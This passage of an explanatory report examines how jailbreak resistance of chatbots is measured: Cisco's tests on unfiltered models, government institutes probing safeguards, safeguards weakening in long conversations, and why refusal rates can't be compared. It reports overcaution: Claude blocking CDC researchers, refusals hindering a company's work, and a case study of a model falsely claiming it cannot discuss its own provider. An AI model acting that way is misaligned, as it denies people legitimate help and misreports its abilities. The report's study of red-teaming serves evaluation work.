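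Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and filters that a product would add. They state that their report "does not characterize deployed-product behavior", although news coverage suggested otherwise. A filter that caught most harmful responses would make the rate of harmful responses reaching users far lower. The reported rates are more relevant to businesses that build their own services on these models and must add these protections themselves.

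Cisco has a commercial interest in that conclusion, because evidence that models need outside protection helps it sell its product AI Defense. Cisco's *Securing Your AI Installs Using AI Defense* (2025) promotes the product to companies as a way to secure the AI applications they develop. The measurements may still be right, and the report includes models that did well, but independent researchers would need the prompts and the scored conversations to check the measurements.

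### Tests by government institutes

Government testers can get access that neither GAO nor Cisco had. From May to August 2025, OpenAI worked with the UK AI Security Institute to test safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a version that can act on a user's behalf. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, OpenAI said it gave the institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, its internal policy guidance and access to its monitoring models. Anthropic said it let British government researchers and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test Claude at several stages of development, along with the classifiers it uses to find jailbreaks.

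| Tester | Object of the test | Access | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Four consumer chatbots | The same as any user | Which layer failed, and how often |
| Conley and Chang | 15 models without product filters | Commercial connection to the models | What a user of the finished product would get |
| UK AI Security Institute, with OpenAI | Safeguards of two products | Unreleased prototypes and a model without guardrails | Whether the released product has the same weaknesses |

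Testers who have a model without guardrails can first find out what it is able to provide, then add the protections one at a time. They could estimate $m$ and $f$ separately, whereas an outsider can observe only the product $mf$. They can also rule out lost ability as the reason for a poor answer, a possibility that complicates the studies of disguise and length.

The institutes look for ways past the safeguards so that the developer can block them. A successful search produces a list of weaknesses, many of which the developer may repair before release, whereas a benchmark measures how often a model refuses a fixed set of requests. Most of what the public knows about the arrangement comes from the companies, which decide what access to give.

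Testers' failure to find a way past a chatbot's safeguards is only weak evidence that the chatbot is safe. Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* discusses an earlier report from the British institute, which warned that limited time and resources had constrained its tests and that real users would probably find more ways past the safeguards. This warning applies even more to a product with hundreds of millions of users, who together make far more attempts than any team of testers.

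### What developers report about long conversations and misuse

OpenAI said in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions. This is important evidence because OpenAI can see conversations that outsiders can't, and because the admission goes against its commercial interest. But the statement was general and didn't include a failure rate, the length at which the decline begins or its cause. Laboratory experiments suggest several possible causes, including the added text, the model's own earlier answers and the additional chances for a random failure.

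OpenAI has since tested whole conversations about self-harm and violence and changed the product. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) describes an OpenAI post of October 30, 2026, which reported more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter and a plan to let ChatGPT end conversations that fixate on violence. Ending a conversation discards its accumulated text, so this could help even if OpenAI doesn't know exactly why long conversations weaken refusal.

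ChatGPT may have refused to help in many of the conversations behind these referrals, so the number of referrals doesn't show how often its safeguards failed. Other reports of misuse have a similar limitation. Constantin writes that hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about poisons after an upgrade in the summer of 2025, and that biology experts judged some of the responses "dangerously accurate". ABC News mentions Anthropic's disclosure that users in Yemen had tried and failed to use its model to build missiles. These cases show that people with dangerous aims use chatbots, but calculating an attack success rate would also require knowing how many similar requests the chatbots refused.

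### Why developers' refusal figures can't be ranked

System cards for new models report refusal or harmless response rates, but each developer uses its own tests. Anthropic reports a harmless response rate of 99.53% for Claude Fable 5.1 on requests that hardly disguise their aim. OpenAI reports a refusal rate of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra on jailbreak prompts designed to succeed. Fable's higher figure is therefore not evidence that it is harder to jailbreak than Astra.

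The two rates also treat partial answers differently, so a model that often gives only the safe part of an answer could score well on Anthropic's measure and badly on OpenAI's. Neither rate reflects all the protections in the finished product.

Over-refusal figures are just as hard to compare. Fable 5.1's rate of 0.34% was measured on Anthropic's own set of harmless requests, and the results on XSTest and FalseReject showed that such rates depend heavily on the set. Two companies' figures could differ only because they chose different requests. A fair ranking would test each product in the form that customers use, with the same requests, the same judge and the same number of attempts.

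For conversations, the developers would also have to agree on what counts as one test. A model that fails on 1% of turns, independently of one another, would fail at least once in 18% of 20-turn conversations and in 63% of 100-turn conversations. Developers could therefore publish 1%, 18% or 63% for the same model, depending on whether they report the rate per turn or per conversation and how long the conversations are. The rise from 18% to 63% comes only from the larger number of turns. Evidence that safeguards weaken as a conversation grows would be a higher failure rate on later turns than on earlier ones, for requests of the same kind.

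### Refusals that get in the way of legitimate work

Deployed safeguards also block people with good reasons to ask. Constantin reports that Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office says that after an OpenAI model broke into a company's systems, the company had to rely on a Chinese model because a US model's refusals hindered its work. The letter is political advocacy and uses the incident to warn that customers may turn to Chinese AI. Neither case shows how often such refusals happen, but in both, they came when users urgently needed help, a harm that tests with harmful requests can't detect.

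*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) analyzes another case of apparent over-refusal, in a single dialogue of 86 turns. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model using people's ratings of responses.) The model readily evaluated outside companies and institutions, but when asked about its own provider or the provider's policies, it repeatedly replied that the function was unavailable or that it lacked internal documents. Lee sorted the responses into normal performance, "functional refusal" of a task the model should be able to do, and remarks about the model's own role, which tended to appear alongside the refusals.

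Lee calls the pattern "learned incapacity" and describes it with a formula for the tendency to refuse:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(A-C)}}$$

Here $A$ is the pressure from safety rules and other constraints, $C$ is the model's competence at the task, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the tendency changes. When $A$ and $C$ are equal, $P$ is one half. Lee presents these quantities as a way to describe the dialogue, not as measurements of anything inside the model. Because Lee infers them from the context and the responses, the same dialogue can't test whether the formula is right.

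This is a report of a single case. It shows that a model can decline questions about its provider while answering similar ones about others, and it can suggest what to test next. It doesn't show how common the behavior is, and Lee leaves that question, along with comparisons between models, to later work. It also doesn't show that the length of the dialogue mattered, because the comparison is between topics, and the model might have refused the same questions on the first turn.

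A small experiment could test whether the refusals depend on the subject, the length of the conversation, or both. A researcher would ask matched questions about the model's provider and about a competitor, some at the start of a conversation and some after 80 turns on neutral subjects, and repeat each version in many fresh conversations. If the model refused questions about its provider equally often at both points, the subject would be the likely cause. If those refusals became more frequent after 80 turns while answers about the competitor stayed the same, length would matter too, but it would be increasing refusals, whereas OpenAI described safeguards weakening in long conversations.
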